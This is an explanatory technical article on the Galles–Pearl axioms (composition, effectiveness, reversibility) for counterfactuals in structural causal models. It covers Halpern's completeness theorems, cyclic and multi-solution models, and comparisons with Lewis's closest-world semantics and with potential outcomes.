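# The Galles–Pearl axioms for structural counterfactuals: composition, effectiveness and reversibility

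## Structural causal models and the three axioms

The Galles–Pearl axioms are three laws about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. The laws are called composition, effectiveness and reversibility, and they apply to counterfactuals computed from equations. A modeller writes one equation for each quantity of interest, replaces some of the equations with constants, solves the resulting system and reads off the answer. The laws hold for every answer obtained this way, whatever the equations are, as long as the system always has exactly one solution.

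The equations are much older than the axioms. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, traces their use in the social sciences to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, and Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, traces his own version to the econometrics of the 1940s and 1950s. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, credits Strotz and Wold (1960) with the first explicit proposal to represent an intervention by deleting an equation from the model. The computer scientists David Galles and Judea Pearl stated the axioms in two papers, published in 1997 and 1998.

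Part of their reason for doing so comes from statistics. Statisticians who follow Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin take "the outcome of unit u under condition x" as a primitive notion, so they have to assume whatever laws they need for it. In a structural model the same quantity is the solution of a set of equations, so its laws can be proved. According to Pearl, the axioms include or imply relationships that statisticians had used extensively and taken as given. The axioms also let someone who knows a few counterfactuals, but not the equations behind them, work out which others must be true.

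### Models, contexts and interventions

A structural causal model has exogenous variables, whose values are set by factors outside the model, and endogenous variables. Each endogenous variable has an equation, a function that determines its value from the values of all the other variables, though most such functions depend on only a few of them. Halpern also gives each variable a range of possible values, normally finite and with at least two members. A context, written u, is an assignment of a value to every exogenous variable.

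Take a garden with a sprinkler that runs only when there is no rain. It has one exogenous variable, whose value u is 1 if the weather brings rain and 0 if it does not, and three endogenous variables:

- rain: R = u
- sprinkler: S = 1 − R
- wet grass: G = max(R, S)

In context u = 1 it rains, the sprinkler is off and the grass is wet, so R = 1, S = 0 and G = 1. Each equation in a causal model determines the value of the variable on its left, so S = 1 − R and R = 1 − S differ as parts of the model even though they are algebraically equivalent.

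An intervention replaces the equations of chosen variables X by constants x. The model that results is a submodel, M_x. The counterfactual Y_x(u) is the value of Y in the solution of M_x in context u: the value Y would have had, in those circumstances, if X had been x. Several settings can stand together in the subscript, and Y(u) with no subscript is the value Y takes when nobody intervenes. These are the values in the garden in context u = 1:

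| Intervention | R | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R = 0 and S = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R = 0 and S = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for S = 1 illustrates Pearl's insistence on distinguishing seeing from doing. Someone who finds the sprinkler running should infer that it is not raining, because the equation S = 1 − R still holds. Turning the sprinkler on by hand deletes that equation, so the person who does it should infer nothing about rain, and R stays at 1. Without the deletion, context u = 1 would require S to be both 1 and 0.

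Observations affect counterfactuals through the context. Suppose the sprinkler is on, and we want to know whether the grass would be wet if the sprinkler had been off. Since S = 1, the context must be u = 0. Setting S = 0 in that context gives R = 0 and G = 0, so the grass would be dry. Pearl calls these steps abduction (find the context from the evidence), action (replace the equation) and prediction (solve). If the evidence is consistent with several contexts, the probability of a counterfactual is the total probability, given the evidence, of the contexts in which it holds. The axioms below apply to each context separately, so they hold whatever the probabilities are.

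Whether Y_x(u) is well defined depends on how many solutions the submodel has, and Halpern sorts models accordingly into three classes, each wider than the one before:

- *Acyclic models.* The variables have an ordering in which none depends on a later one. The garden is acyclic, with the order R, S, G. (The papers also call these models "recursive".)
- *Unique-solution models.* The equations have exactly one solution in every context and under every intervention.
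- *Arbitrary models.* The equations may have one solution, several or none.

Every acyclic model is a unique-solution model, because one can solve for the variables in order, and an intervention only makes this easier. Some cyclic models are unique-solution models too, as an example below shows. Galles and Pearl required a unique solution in their 1998 paper, and Halpern later relaxed the requirement.

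### Composition

Composition concerns an extra intervention that changes nothing:

If W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u).

Composition means that if setting X to x gives W the value w, then also intervening to set W to w does not change any other variable Y. X, W and Y can be any endogenous variables, and X can also be a set of variables or empty.

In the garden, stopping the rain starts the sprinkler, S_{R=0}(1) = 1, and the grass is wet, G_{R=0}(1) = 1. If someone stops the rain and also switches the sprinkler on, the grass is still wet, G_{R=0,S=1}(1) = 1, as composition requires. If someone stops the rain and holds the sprinkler off, the grass is dry, G_{R=0,S=0}(1) = 0. Composition does not apply to this last case, because the sprinkler would have been on if only the rain had been stopped.

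The proof starts from the solution of M_x, which gives W the value w. The submodel M_xw differs from M_x only in the equation for W, which becomes W = w. The solution of M_x satisfies that equation, so it also solves M_xw. If M_xw has only one solution, Y therefore has the same value in both models.

Halpern's version of the composition axiom is equivalent to Galles and Pearl's when every counterfactual has exactly one value. In Halpern's version, if W_x(u) = w and Y_x(u) = y, then Y_xw(u) = y. Galles and Pearl's version also allows the converse inference, from W_x(u) = w and Y_xw(u) = y to Y_x(u) = y. To derive the converse from Halpern's version, suppose W_x(u) = w and Y_xw(u) = y, and let y′ be the value of Y_x(u). Halpern's version gives Y_xw(u) = y′, so y′ = y because Y_xw(u) has only one value.

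Statisticians call the special case of composition with no prior intervention the consistency condition: if W(u) = w, then Y_w(u) = Y(u). For example, a patient who chose a treatment would have responded the same way if an experimenter had assigned it. In the garden, the sprinkler is off in context u = 1, so intervening to turn it off leaves the grass as it was. Pearl notes that consistency is a theorem in structural models, and *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* defends that view against statisticians who treat consistency as an assumption.

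### Effectiveness

Effectiveness is the simplest of the three:

X_xw(u) = x.

If an intervention sets X to x, then X has the value x, whatever else the intervention sets. This follows directly because X = x is one of the equations of the submodel. In the garden example, R_{R=0}(1) = 0, although the weather would have made R equal to 1. Similarly, S_{R=0,S=0}(1) = 0, although the sprinkler would have been on under its original equation.

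Effectiveness is trivial to anyone who has the equations, but it is still needed because the axioms are meant for reasoning from counterfactual statements alone. Nothing in the notation itself prevents someone from assigning R_{R=0}(1) the value 1, and effectiveness rules out such assignments. The axiom also limits "had X been x" to successful interventions, so a failed attempt to stop the rain does not count as setting R = 0.

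### Reversibility

Reversibility takes two counterfactuals as premises:

If Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y, for Y and W distinct.

Suppose that X is at x. Suppose also that setting W to w would bring Y to y, and that setting Y to y would bring W to w. Then Y has the value y without either setting. (So does W have the value w, by the same reasoning with the two variables exchanged.)

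The garden example illustrates reversibility with X empty. In context u = 1, setting R to 1 gives S = 0, and setting S to 0 gives R = 1. Reversibility therefore implies that S is 0 without any intervention, which is true in the model. The axiom does not apply to the values R = 0 and S = 1 because the second premise fails. Setting R to 0 gives S = 1, but setting S to 1 leaves R at 1, since the sprinkler does not affect the weather.

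Halpern calls reversibility perhaps the least obvious of the axioms. Unlike the others, it lets us draw a conclusion about a smaller intervention from two larger ones. If we know what happens when we force W and what happens when we force Y, we can infer what happens when we force neither. Composition instead starts with an intervention and adds to it. Reversibility is also the only one of the three axioms that can fail in David Lewis's rival account, which evaluates counterfactuals at the closest possible worlds.

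The words "for Y and W distinct" were added later. Galles and Pearl (1998) and Halpern (2000) omitted them, and Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, points out that the axiom is false without them. If W and Y are the same variable, both premises reduce to Y_xy(u) = y, which effectiveness guarantees for every y. The axiom would then imply that Y_x(u) equals every value in its range. In the garden example, it would let us infer from R_{R=0}(1) = 0 that it is not raining in context u = 1, although it is raining in that context.

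In acyclic models, reversibility follows from composition and the ordering of the variables, so it adds nothing as a separate axiom. If both premises of reversibility hold, one of Y and W still comes before the other in the ordering, because the model is acyclic.

- If Y comes before W, then setting W cannot affect Y. So Y_x(u) = Y_xw(u) = y, which is the conclusion.
- If W comes before Y, then setting Y cannot affect W. So W_x(u) = W_xy(u) = w. Composition now applies, since W already has the value w under X = x, and gives Y_x(u) = Y_xw(u) = y.

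This is essentially Galles and Pearl's argument, as Halpern reports. It assumes only that at most one of the variables Y and W affects the other, which is weaker than assuming a full ordering.

When Y and W affect each other, neither case applies, and the proof has to use the uniqueness of solutions. Halpern takes a to be the solution of M_xw and b the solution of M_xy, both in context u. In a, W equals w by intervention and Y equals y by the first premise. In b, Y equals y by intervention and W equals w by the second premise. So a and b agree on X, Y and W. Every other variable keeps its original equation in M_xw, M_xy and M_xyw, the submodel where X, Y and W are all set. Hence a and b both solve M_xyw, which has only one solution, so a = b.

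It remains to show that a solves M_x, where Y and W both have their own equations. It satisfies the equation for Y because M_xw keeps that equation. It satisfies the equation for W because b does and a = b. The other equations are the same in M_x as in M_xw, so a satisfies them too. Since M_x has only one solution, that solution is a, and Y_x(u) = y. The argument requires Y and W to be distinct. If they were one variable, M_xw and M_xy would both lack its equation, and nothing would guarantee that a satisfies it.

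### Two models with feedback

Two small models from Halpern's paper show what the uniqueness condition does. Each has two endogenous variables that depend on each other, and no exogenous variables, so there is only one context.

In the first model, X and Y range over −1, 0 and 1, with the equations X = Y and Y = −X. The model is cyclic, but its only solution is X = 0 and Y = 0. It also has exactly one solution under every intervention, since setting X to x gives Y = −x and setting Y to y gives X = y. It is therefore a unique-solution model, and reversibility must hold in it. The premises of reversibility require y = −x and x = y, which only x = y = 0 satisfies, and Y is indeed 0 without intervention. If X and Y could only be −1 or 1, the same equations would have no solution without an intervention on X or Y.

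The second model has X = Y and Y = X, over the values 0 and 1. It could describe two people who each copy the other. Setting either variable fixes the other, so the model has a unique solution under any single intervention. With nothing set, however, both X = Y = 0 and X = Y = 1 are solutions, so Y(u) is not defined. Applying reversibility anyway leads to a contradiction. Setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 and setting Y to 1 gives X = 1, so reversibility gives Y = 1. The same reasoning with 0 in place of 1 gives Y = 0.

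To show that equations like these can describe real systems, Halpern gives the examples of supply and demand and of rabbit and wolf populations. The variables in these systems depend on each other, and the solutions of the equations represent equilibria, of which there may be several or none. He also suggests reading such equations as a compressed description of a process in time, in which each variable responds to the values at the previous moment. The copying pair then stays at 0 if both variables start at 0, and at 1 if both start at 1, but the equations omit these starting values. If the two variables start out different, they swap values forever. Even a unique solution does not guarantee stability. Started from X = Y = 1, the model X = Y, Y = −X cycles through four states without ever reaching its only solution, X = Y = 0.

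When a model can have several solutions, a claim about it must specify whether it concerns all of them or only some. Halpern remarks that composition stays valid in arbitrary models if "Y_x(u) = y" means that Y is y in every solution. That seems to be a mistake. Consider a model with three variables that take values 0 and 1, where W = Y, Y = Z, and Z equals Y when W is 0 and 1 − Y when W is 1. Its only solution has all three variables at 0. Setting W to 0, the value it already has, leaves the equations Y = Z and Z = Y. The old solution survives, as in the proof of composition above, but Y = Z = 1 is now also a solution, so Y is no longer 0 in every solution. The version of composition that Halpern adopts as an axiom for arbitrary models is still valid, because it concerns what holds in some solution.

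## Which axioms are complete for which models

The three axioms are sound, meaning that whatever follows from them is true in every unique-solution model. Conversely, a system of axioms is complete for a class of models if every statement that is true in all of those models has a proof from the axioms. With a complete system, someone who knows a few counterfactuals can in principle derive everything they imply without writing down an equation. Whether a system is complete depends on the class of models and on which statements the language can express.

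### What Galles and Pearl proved

Galles and Pearl's 1998 theorem covers models that all share one causal order, given in advance. To composition and effectiveness they add an axiom for that order, which Halpern labels Ord:

Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u) if Y comes before W.

One axiom is that intervening on a variable never changes another variable that comes earlier in the given order. The axioms also include equality (no counterfactual has two values) and definiteness (every counterfactual has some value in the variable's range). Reversibility is not needed as an axiom because it follows from composition and the order. The theorem is that, for any set S of counterfactual statements and any further statement σ, if σ is true in every model with the given order in which all of S is true, then σ can be proved from S and the axioms.

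Each statement in S, and σ itself, is an equation of the form X_y(u) = x or a conjunction of such equations. Galles and Pearl did not say this explicitly, but Pearl confirmed it to Halpern in 1997. Halpern objects that this language cannot express the equality and definiteness axioms, which need "not" and "or" respectively. A proof will therefore usually contain sentences outside the language, even when its premises and conclusion are equations.

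In the garden example, suppose that in context u = 1 the grass is wet whether someone holds the sprinkler on or off, so G_{S=1}(1) = G_{S=0}(1) = 1. Then the grass is also wet if nobody touches the sprinkler. By definiteness, the sprinkler left alone is either on or off. If it is off, composition gives G(1) = G_{S=0}(1) = 1, and if it is on, composition gives G(1) = G_{S=1}(1) = 1. The step "either on or off" is a disjunction, which a language that allows only conjunctions cannot express.

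Halpern nonetheless finds the theorem correct. Galles and Pearl allow proofs to use "the rules of logic", which he takes to mean ordinary propositional logic, and on that reading their result follows from his. He assumes that the signature (the list of variables with their ranges) is finite. All of S and all instances of Ord can then be joined into one conjunction S*, and σ follows from S in the ordered models exactly when "S* implies σ" is true in every unique-solution model. His remedy is to allow "and", "or" and "not" between counterfactual equations from the start, so that every line of a proof is a statement in the language.

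### Halpern's axioms C0–C6

In this richer language Halpern states seven axioms. The only rule of inference is modus ponens: from φ and "φ implies ψ", infer ψ.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | all propositional tautologies | ordinary logic applies |
| C1, equality | X_y(u) = x ⇒ X_y(u) ≠ x′, if x ≠ x′ | no variable has two values |
| C2, definiteness | X_y(u) = x₁ ∨ … ∨ X_y(u) = xₙ, where x₁, …, xₙ is the whole range of X | every variable has a value |
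| C3, composition | (W_x(u) = w ∧ Y_x(u) = y) ⇒ Y_xw(u) = y | setting W to the value it already has changes nothing |
| C4, effectiveness | X_xw(u) = x | a variable set to x has the value x |
| C5, reversibility | (Y_xw(u) = y ∧ W_xy(u) = w) ⇒ Y_x(u) = y, for Y and W distinct | if w brings about y and y brings about w, then Y is already y |
| C6, recursiveness | (X₀ ⇝ X₁ ∧ … ∧ Xₖ₋₁ ⇝ Xₖ) ⇒ ¬(Xₖ ⇝ X₀) | influence never runs in a circle |

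The arrow in C6 abbreviates a longer formula. "Y affects Z", written Y ⇝ Z, means that for some context u, some setting x of other endogenous variables (possibly none) and some value y, Z_xy(u) differs from Z_x(u). In a given context, an effect may appear only when other variables are set. In context u = 1 of the garden, the grass is wet whether the sprinkler is on or off. But if the rain is held at 0, switching the sprinkler off dries the grass, so S affects G.

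Halpern proves two completeness theorems for this language:

- C0–C5 are sound and complete for unique-solution models.
- C0–C4 together with C6 are sound and complete for acyclic models.

The acyclic system omits C5 because C5 follows from C3 and C6. Ord specifies a particular order, but C6 requires only that some order exist, so the theorem covers all acyclic models over a signature at once.

C6 is an infinite family of axioms, one for each length of circle, and Halpern shows with an example that the axiom for the shortest circles is not enough. Three variables X₀, X₁ and X₂ each take the value 0, 1 or 2. Each variable equals 2 if the next one is 1, and 0 otherwise, with X₀ counting as the next after X₂. No equation outputs 1, so without intervention all three variables are 0. Setting X₁ to 1 changes X₀ to 2, but X₂ stays at 0 because it changes only when X₀ is 1. By symmetry, X₁ affects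 X₀, X₂ affects X₁ and X₀ affects X₂, but no two variables affect each other. The model is therefore cyclic, even though it has a unique solution under every intervention and satisfies C0–C5 and the pairwise case of C6. The same construction with more variables gives longer circles that contain no shorter one, so C6 has to exclude circles of every length.

### How the completeness proof works

A formula is consistent if its negation cannot be proved from the axioms. Halpern shows that every consistent formula is true in some model of the relevant class. This establishes completeness, because if a formula were true in every model of the class but had no proof, its negation would be consistent and so true in one of those models, which is a contradiction.

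Any consistent formula can be extended to a maximal consistent set C by adding formulas as long as the set stays consistent. For every formula, C contains either that formula or its negation. By equality and definiteness, C assigns exactly one value to each term X_y(u). So far C is only a table of counterfactuals, and the next step is to find equations that generate it.

Halpern defines the equations from the terms in which every variable but one is set. If C contains X_y(u) = x, where y fixes all the endogenous variables other than X, then the equation for X returns x for the inputs u and y. These equations define a complete model M. Halpern then uses induction on the number of free variables to show that M also agrees with C about interventions that leave several variables free. When no variables are free, M and C agree by effectiveness. When one is free, they agree because of how he defined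 the equations.

Suppose an intervention y leaves at least two variables free, and let v be the list of values that C gives to all the variables under y. If we also set one of the free variables, W, to its value w in v, composition ensures that C gives every other variable the same value as before. One fewer variable is now free, so by the induction hypothesis v is the solution of M_yw. It therefore satisfies every equation of M_y except possibly the one for W. The same argument with a different free variable covers the equation for W, so v solves M_y.

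Reversibility is needed to show that v is the only solution of M_y. Suppose M_y had another solution v′, which gives some free variable Z a value z′ different from its value in v. Let W be another free variable, with value w′ in v′. Then v′ also solves M_yw′ and M_yz′. These models have fewer free variables, so by the induction hypothesis C contains both Z_yw′(u) = z′ and W_yz′(u) = w′. By reversibility, C also contains Z_y(u) = z′. But C already gives Z_y(u) a different value, which contradicts equality.

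The two people who copy each other, with X = Y and Y = X, show why this step is needed. In one table of counterfactuals for them, setting either variable gives the other the same value, and both are 0 when nobody intervenes. This table satisfies C1–C4, but no unique-solution model generates it, because the equations read off from it are also solved by X = Y = 1. The table violates reversibility, which requires Y to be 1 when nobody intervenes because setting either variable to 1 makes the other 1.

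For acyclic models the construction is the same, except that C6 is used to order the variables. Y must come before Z whenever C contains "Y affects Z", and some total order meets all these requirements because C6 rules out cycles. If the equation for Z gives different results for two values of Y, at least one of those results differs from the value Z has when no intervention sets Y. Y then affects Z and comes earlier in the order, so no equation depends on a later variable.

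### Models with several solutions or none

Definiteness fails once a model can have more than one solution. In the copying pair, "X is 0" is not true in all solutions and neither is "X is 1", although "X is 0 or 1" is. Besides separating "every solution" from "some solution", the language now needs to describe several variables within a single solution. Halpern borrows notation for this from dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about computer programs. With the context left implicit,

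- [X ← x]φ means that φ holds in all solutions after X is set to x;
- ⟨X ← x⟩φ means that φ holds in at least one of them.

If the equations have no solutions when X is set to x, every statement of the form [X ← x]φ is vacuously true and every statement of the form ⟨X ← x⟩φ is false. In unique-solution models the two forms are equivalent, so the richer language can express nothing that the simpler one cannot. Halpern did not find a complete system for arbitrary models in the simpler language, and he did not think one would be of great interest.

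His composition axiom for arbitrary models uses the "some solution" form:

⟨X ← x⟩(W = w ∧ Y = y) ⇒ ⟨X ← x, W ← w⟩(Y = y),

where Y may be a whole list of variables. Contrary to his remark, the "all solutions" form is not valid, as the example with W, Y and Z showed. For a model with no solutions, two variables are enough to refute it. Let A = 1 − B and B = A, over 0 and 1. The equations have no solution, so "A = 1 and B = 0" is vacuously true in all of them. If composition held in this form, setting A to 1 would leave B at 0, but the equation B = A makes it 1.

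Reversibility needs a longer statement. Let Z list all the variables other than X, Y and W. The axiom has two premises:

- setting X to x and Y to y allows a solution in which W is w and Z is z;
- setting X to x and W to w allows a solution in which Y is y and Z is z.

The conclusion is that setting X to x alone allows a solution in which W is w, Y is y and Z is z. Including Z ensures that both premises describe the same assignment. Without it, the axiom would be false. A counterexample has four variables over 0 and 1, with P = Q, Q = P, W = P and Y = 1 − P. Setting Y to 1 allows a solution with W = 1, in which P is 1. Setting W to 1 allows a solution with Y = 1, in which P is 0. But no solution of the original equations has both W = 1 and Y = 1.

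Definiteness still holds with the disjunction moved inside the brackets, meaning that in every solution, X has one of the values in its range. So does a weaker form of uniqueness, since setting all the variables but one leaves exactly one possible value for the last, whose equation is a function. Halpern adds two standard laws for "in all solutions" and one that keeps different contexts separate, and proves the resulting system complete for arbitrary models. Adding an axiom that every intervention has exactly one solution gives a system for unique-solution models, and adding C6 as well gives one for acyclic models.

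In *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, Barbero points out that the list for arbitrary models lacks an axiom stating that setting every variable leaves a solution, namely the assignment imposed. The other axioms do not imply this, because in the copying pair they all remain true if we stipulate that setting X to 0 and Y to 1 has no solution. Halpern agreed that the axiom belongs on the list, and Halpern and Peters (2022) include it in *Reasoning about Causal Models with Infinitely Many Variables*.

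### The cost of deciding

A formula is satisfiable if it is true in at least one model of the class. Since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, a test for satisfiability also decides what the axioms can prove. Halpern notes that for a fixed finite signature, the test takes time proportional to the length of the formula, simply because there are finitely many models to try. The constant factor is very large, since ten two-valued endogenous variables and a single context already allow 2^5120 models.

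In acyclic and unique-solution models, whether a formula is satisfiable depends only on the variables that appear in it. In arbitrary models, it can also depend on other variables in the signature. For example, the formula "after setting X to 0, Y is 0 in some solution and 1 in some solution" is unsatisfiable if X and Y are the only variables, because the equation for Y returns one value when X is 0. Adding a third variable Z makes the formula satisfiable, since the equations Y = Z and Z = Y allow both values of Y.

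When the signature is part of the input, satisfiability in acyclic models is NP-complete. One can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The procedure guesses an order of the variables and the solutions for the interventions that the formula mentions, then verifies that they are consistent. This avoids writing out the equations, which could take far too long. Halpern proved that the problem is at least as hard for the other two classes. He believed it was NP-complete for these too, but had not been able to prove it.

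Restricting the language to conjunctions does not make the acyclic problem easier, because composition lets a conjunction express "or". To express "p₁ or not p₂ or p₃", we represent each p by a variable X with values 0 and 1, and add a variable Y. We then assert that Y is 1 without intervention and 0 after setting X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0. If the three X variables already had those values, the intervention would change nothing and Y would stay at 1. At least one of them must therefore have a different value, which is what the disjunction requires.

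### Infinitely many variables

Systems that change in continuous time need infinitely many variables, such as the temperature at each moment t. To handle them, Halpern and Peters replace the equations with generalized models that assign a set of possible outcomes directly to each context and permitted intervention. These models only have to satisfy effectiveness. Composition corresponds to an additional property, coherence, which means that if an outcome already gives some variables certain values, setting them to those values keeps that outcome possible. A second axiom guarantees at least one outcome, and a third guarantees at most one. For models with any combination of these properties, the basic axioms plus the axioms for those properties are complete.

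Acyclicity can also be axiomatized, but this requires a stronger axiom than C6, because a variable can affect two others jointly without affecting either alone. For example, suppose that A and B must be equal when C is set to 0 and must differ when C is set to 1. Under either setting, A can still be 0 or 1, and so can B.

Halpern and Peters omit reversibility because, with infinitely many variables, no finite formula can state the values of all the others. For a variable X with infinitely many values, definiteness becomes an infinite disjunction, so they replace it with a rule of inference. Roughly, to show that a condition ψ is impossible after an intervention, it is enough to show that ψ excludes every value of X that the formulas mention and one value that they do not. That one value can stand for every other unmentioned value because the language only compares values for equality. The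 rule would fail if the language could also express "X is greater than 2".

Halpern's axiom system is incomplete when the language covers only some interventions, even for finite models. In an example from Halpern and Peters, Suzy turns over one of two shells, one of which hides a dollar, and the house then turns over the other. The only permitted interventions are her two choices. Both shells end up turned over either way, but she wins a dollar with one choice and nothing with the other. This pattern satisfies every axiom for arbitrary structural models, so it can't be refuted from them. But no structural model can produce it, because no equation can give her winnings as a function of which shells are face up.

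### Indeterministic laws

Halpern suggested at the end of his paper that his results would extend easily to laws that only partly determine an effect, but he had not checked the details. Barbero works them out. In Barbero's models, a law is a relation that permits some values of the effect, given the values of its causes, and excludes the rest. For example, a tossed coin may land heads or tails but will not stay in the pocket. Barbero must therefore drop the axiom that setting all the variables but one determines the last.

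When laws allow more than one outcome, composition holds only in its "some solution" form. Suppose that Alice tossed a coin and got heads. An intervention that makes her toss it sets a variable to the value it already had, but amounts to a fresh toss, which could come up tails. Heads is still possible, as this form of the axiom requires, but no longer certain. So the consistency condition that statisticians rely on fails for such laws.

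Reversibility holds when a model describes one fully specified situation, and fails when it represents uncertainty about which situation is actual. In Barbero's example, two switches don't influence each other, and we know only that exactly one is on. If someone turns on the left switch, the right one may also be on, since it may have been on already. Likewise, if someone turns on the right switch, the left one may also be on. Both premises of reversibility hold, but its conclusion, that both switches may be on without any intervention, contradicts what we know.

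## The axioms compared with closest worlds, potential outcomes and provability

Structural equations are only one way to interpret counterfactuals. Philosophers usually evaluate them at the closest possible worlds, many statisticians treat them as primitive quantities called potential outcomes, and one proposal in decision theory treats them as claims about what a proof system can prove. Effectiveness holds in all three accounts, though for potential outcomes it is an added assumption. Reversibility can fail in all three, and composition can fail for potential outcomes.

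### Closest worlds

In David Lewis's 1973 semantics, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true at a world w if, among the worlds where A is true, B holds in all those closest to w. Each world has its own ranking of worlds by closeness to it. Every world is closest to itself, and other worlds may tie. Robert Stalnaker's 1968 version rules out ties, so there is exactly one closest world where A is true.

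To compare this account with structural models, Halpern treats a world as an assignment of values to the endogenous variables and assumes that every assignment occurs at some world. In the garden example with u = 1, the actual world is (R, S, G) = (1, 0, 1). To agree with the equations, the closest world without rain must be (0, 1, 1), where the sprinkler is on and the grass is wet. The world (0, 0, 1) differs from the actual one in fewer variables, but its grass is wet with neither rain nor sprinkler. Counting differences would therefore select the wrong world, so closeness here must depend on the equations.

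Effectiveness holds because X is x in every world where X is x. Composition also holds. If W is w in all the closest worlds with X = x, then those are also the closest worlds with X = x and W = w, so Y is the same in both cases.

Reversibility can fail in closest-world semantics. In Halpern's example, three variables each take the value 0 or 1, and the actual world is (0, 0, 0). The next closest world is (1, 0, 0), then (1, 1, 1), and the other five worlds are further away.

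- If X₁ were 1, X₂ would be 0, because the closest such world is (1, 0, 0).
- If X₁ and X₂ were 1, X₃ would be 1, because the closest such world is (1, 1, 1).
- If X₁ and X₃ were 1, X₂ would be 1, for the same reason.

X₂ is 0 when only X₁ is set to 1, but reversibility would let us infer from the last two statements that it is 1. With X₁ at 1, the other two variables behave like the two people who copy each other and stay at 0 if left alone. The equations for the copying pair cannot single out 0, but a closeness order can, because it measures distance from the actual world.

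Galles and Pearl concluded in 1998 that acyclic structural models add no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those of Lewis's framework. Taken literally, this is false, because reversibility holds in every acyclic model but fails in the closeness order above. Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant to restrict both sides of the comparison to the acyclic case, but nobody had yet defined an acyclic closeness order.

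Halpern defines an acyclic closeness structure as one with a single closest world for each antecedent and an ordering of the variables in which setting a later variable never changes an earlier one. The order in the example does not qualify, because setting X₂ changes X₃ and setting X₃ changes X₂. Under this definition, exactly the same statements are valid in acyclic structural models and in acyclic closeness structures. To turn a structural model into a closeness structure, Halpern makes the solution of each submodel the closest world for the corresponding intervention. In the other direction, he takes the variables in order and reads each variable's equation from the closest worlds in which all the earlier variables are set.

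The match covers only antecedents that an intervention can express. An intervention cannot express "if it had not rained or the sprinkler had been off", because this antecedent does not specify which equations to replace.

### Counterfactuals that no closeness order reproduces

Beyond acyclic models the match breaks down in the other direction as well. Halpern's counterexample has three variables with values 0 and 1:

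- X₁ is 1 exactly when X₃ is 1 and X₂ is 0.
- X₂ is 1 exactly when X₁ is 1 and X₃ is 0.
- X₃ is 1 exactly when X₂ is 1 and X₁ is 0.

Without intervention, X₁ cannot be 1, since that would need X₃ = 1 and X₂ = 0, and X₃ = 1 needs X₂ = 1. With X₁ at 0, X₂ is 0, and then X₃ is 0 as well. Setting any one variable to 0 also gives all zeros, and setting two variables leaves a single equation to fix the third. The remaining interventions have one solution each:

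| Intervention | (X₁, X₂, X₃) |
|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| X₂ = 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| X₃ = 1 | (1, 0, 1) |

This is therefore a unique-solution model, and it satisfies all three Galles–Pearl axioms. Suppose some closeness order gave the same answers. X₂ is 1 in both (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and by the table, (0, 1, 1) must be the closest world with X₂ = 1, so it is closer than (1, 1, 0). Similarly, (1, 0, 1) is closer than (0, 1, 1), because X₃ is 1 in both, and (1, 1, 0) is closer than (1, 0, 1), because X₁ is 1 in both. These comparisons form a cycle, which no order allows.

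Two variables are enough for such a circle if they have three values each, as in the unique-solution model X = Y, Y = −X over −1, 0 and 1. Setting X to 1 gives (1, −1), and setting Y to −1 gives (−1, −1). Both worlds have Y = −1, so (−1, −1) must be closer than (1, −1). By the same reasoning, setting X to −1 makes (−1, 1) closer than (−1, −1), setting Y to 1 makes (1, 1) closer than (−1, 1), and setting X to 1 makes (1, −1) closer than (1, 1), which completes the circle.

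Unique-solution models and closeness structures are thus incomparable, because each class satisfies laws that the other breaks. Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside one axiom in the system of Lewis's that they used for comparison. They derived all the others from composition, effectiveness and reversibility, but this one has "or" in its antecedent, and they considered it irrelevant because interventions never contain "or". Their argument does not use acyclicity, so if it were correct it would apply to the three-variable model too.

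Halpern's diagnosis is that a proof can start and end with statements free of "or" and still need one in between. In the system he uses, the axiom in question allows us to combine "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" into "if A or B, then C". One consequence is that if A would bring about B, and B would bring about C, then C would hold if A or B did. Applied to the three-variable model, this gives a contradiction:

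1. X₁ = 1 brings about X₂ = 1, which brings about X₃ = 1. So if X₁ or X₂ were 1, X₃ would be 1.
2. X₃ = 1 brings about X₂ = 0. So if any of the three were 1, X₂ would be 0.
3. By symmetry, X₁ and X₃ would be 0 too. So if at least one variable were 1, none would be.

No such proof exists without the "or" axiom, because the system's other axioms, restricted to antecedents without "or", are all true in the three-variable model.

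Halpern doubts that cyclic models with unique solutions matter in practice. He finds it hard to check that a cyclic model has unique solutions, and he knows of no interesting real situation that needs such a model. The equations linking pressure and volume are cyclic, but he suggests that adding time may make them acyclic. He expects the useful cyclic models to have several solutions and to fit Lewis's framework, where several worlds can tie for closest.

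The doubt may be too strong. If X is the price of a good and Y the quantity sold, both measured from their equilibrium values, then X = Y and Y = −X form a simple model of supply and demand. Under the first equation sellers ask more for larger quantities, and under the second buyers buy less at higher prices. Textbook models of this kind usually have exactly one equilibrium.

### Potential outcomes

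Statisticians in the tradition of Neyman and Rubin start from a table in which each row is a unit, such as a patient, and each column is a potential outcome Y_x, the unit's value of Y under treatment x. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, define a Rubin causal model as such a table with a probability for each unit. Some columns may be missing, because many statisticians refuse to define outcomes for treatments that nobody could administer. Ibeling and Icard assume effectiveness, but the entries need not satisfy composition or reversibility.

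They call a Rubin causal model representable if some structural model with unique solutions gives the same joint probabilities for its potential outcomes. They show that a Rubin causal model is representable exactly when we can fill in all the missing columns of its table of potential outcomes so that the full table obeys composition and reversibility. The proof relies on Halpern's completeness theorem, whose construction turns a full table into equations.

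The columns already in the table may contain no violations even when the table cannot be completed without one. In a drug trial, let Z be the assigned treatment, X whether the patient takes the drug, and Y whether the patient recovers. Suppose a patient would recover if we set only X to 1, but would not recover if we also set Z to any value. The table has no column for Z_{X=1}, the assignment this patient would have had if made to take the drug, so we cannot yet apply composition. Whichever value we enter there will violate composition, which requires Y to be the same whether or not we also set Z to that value.

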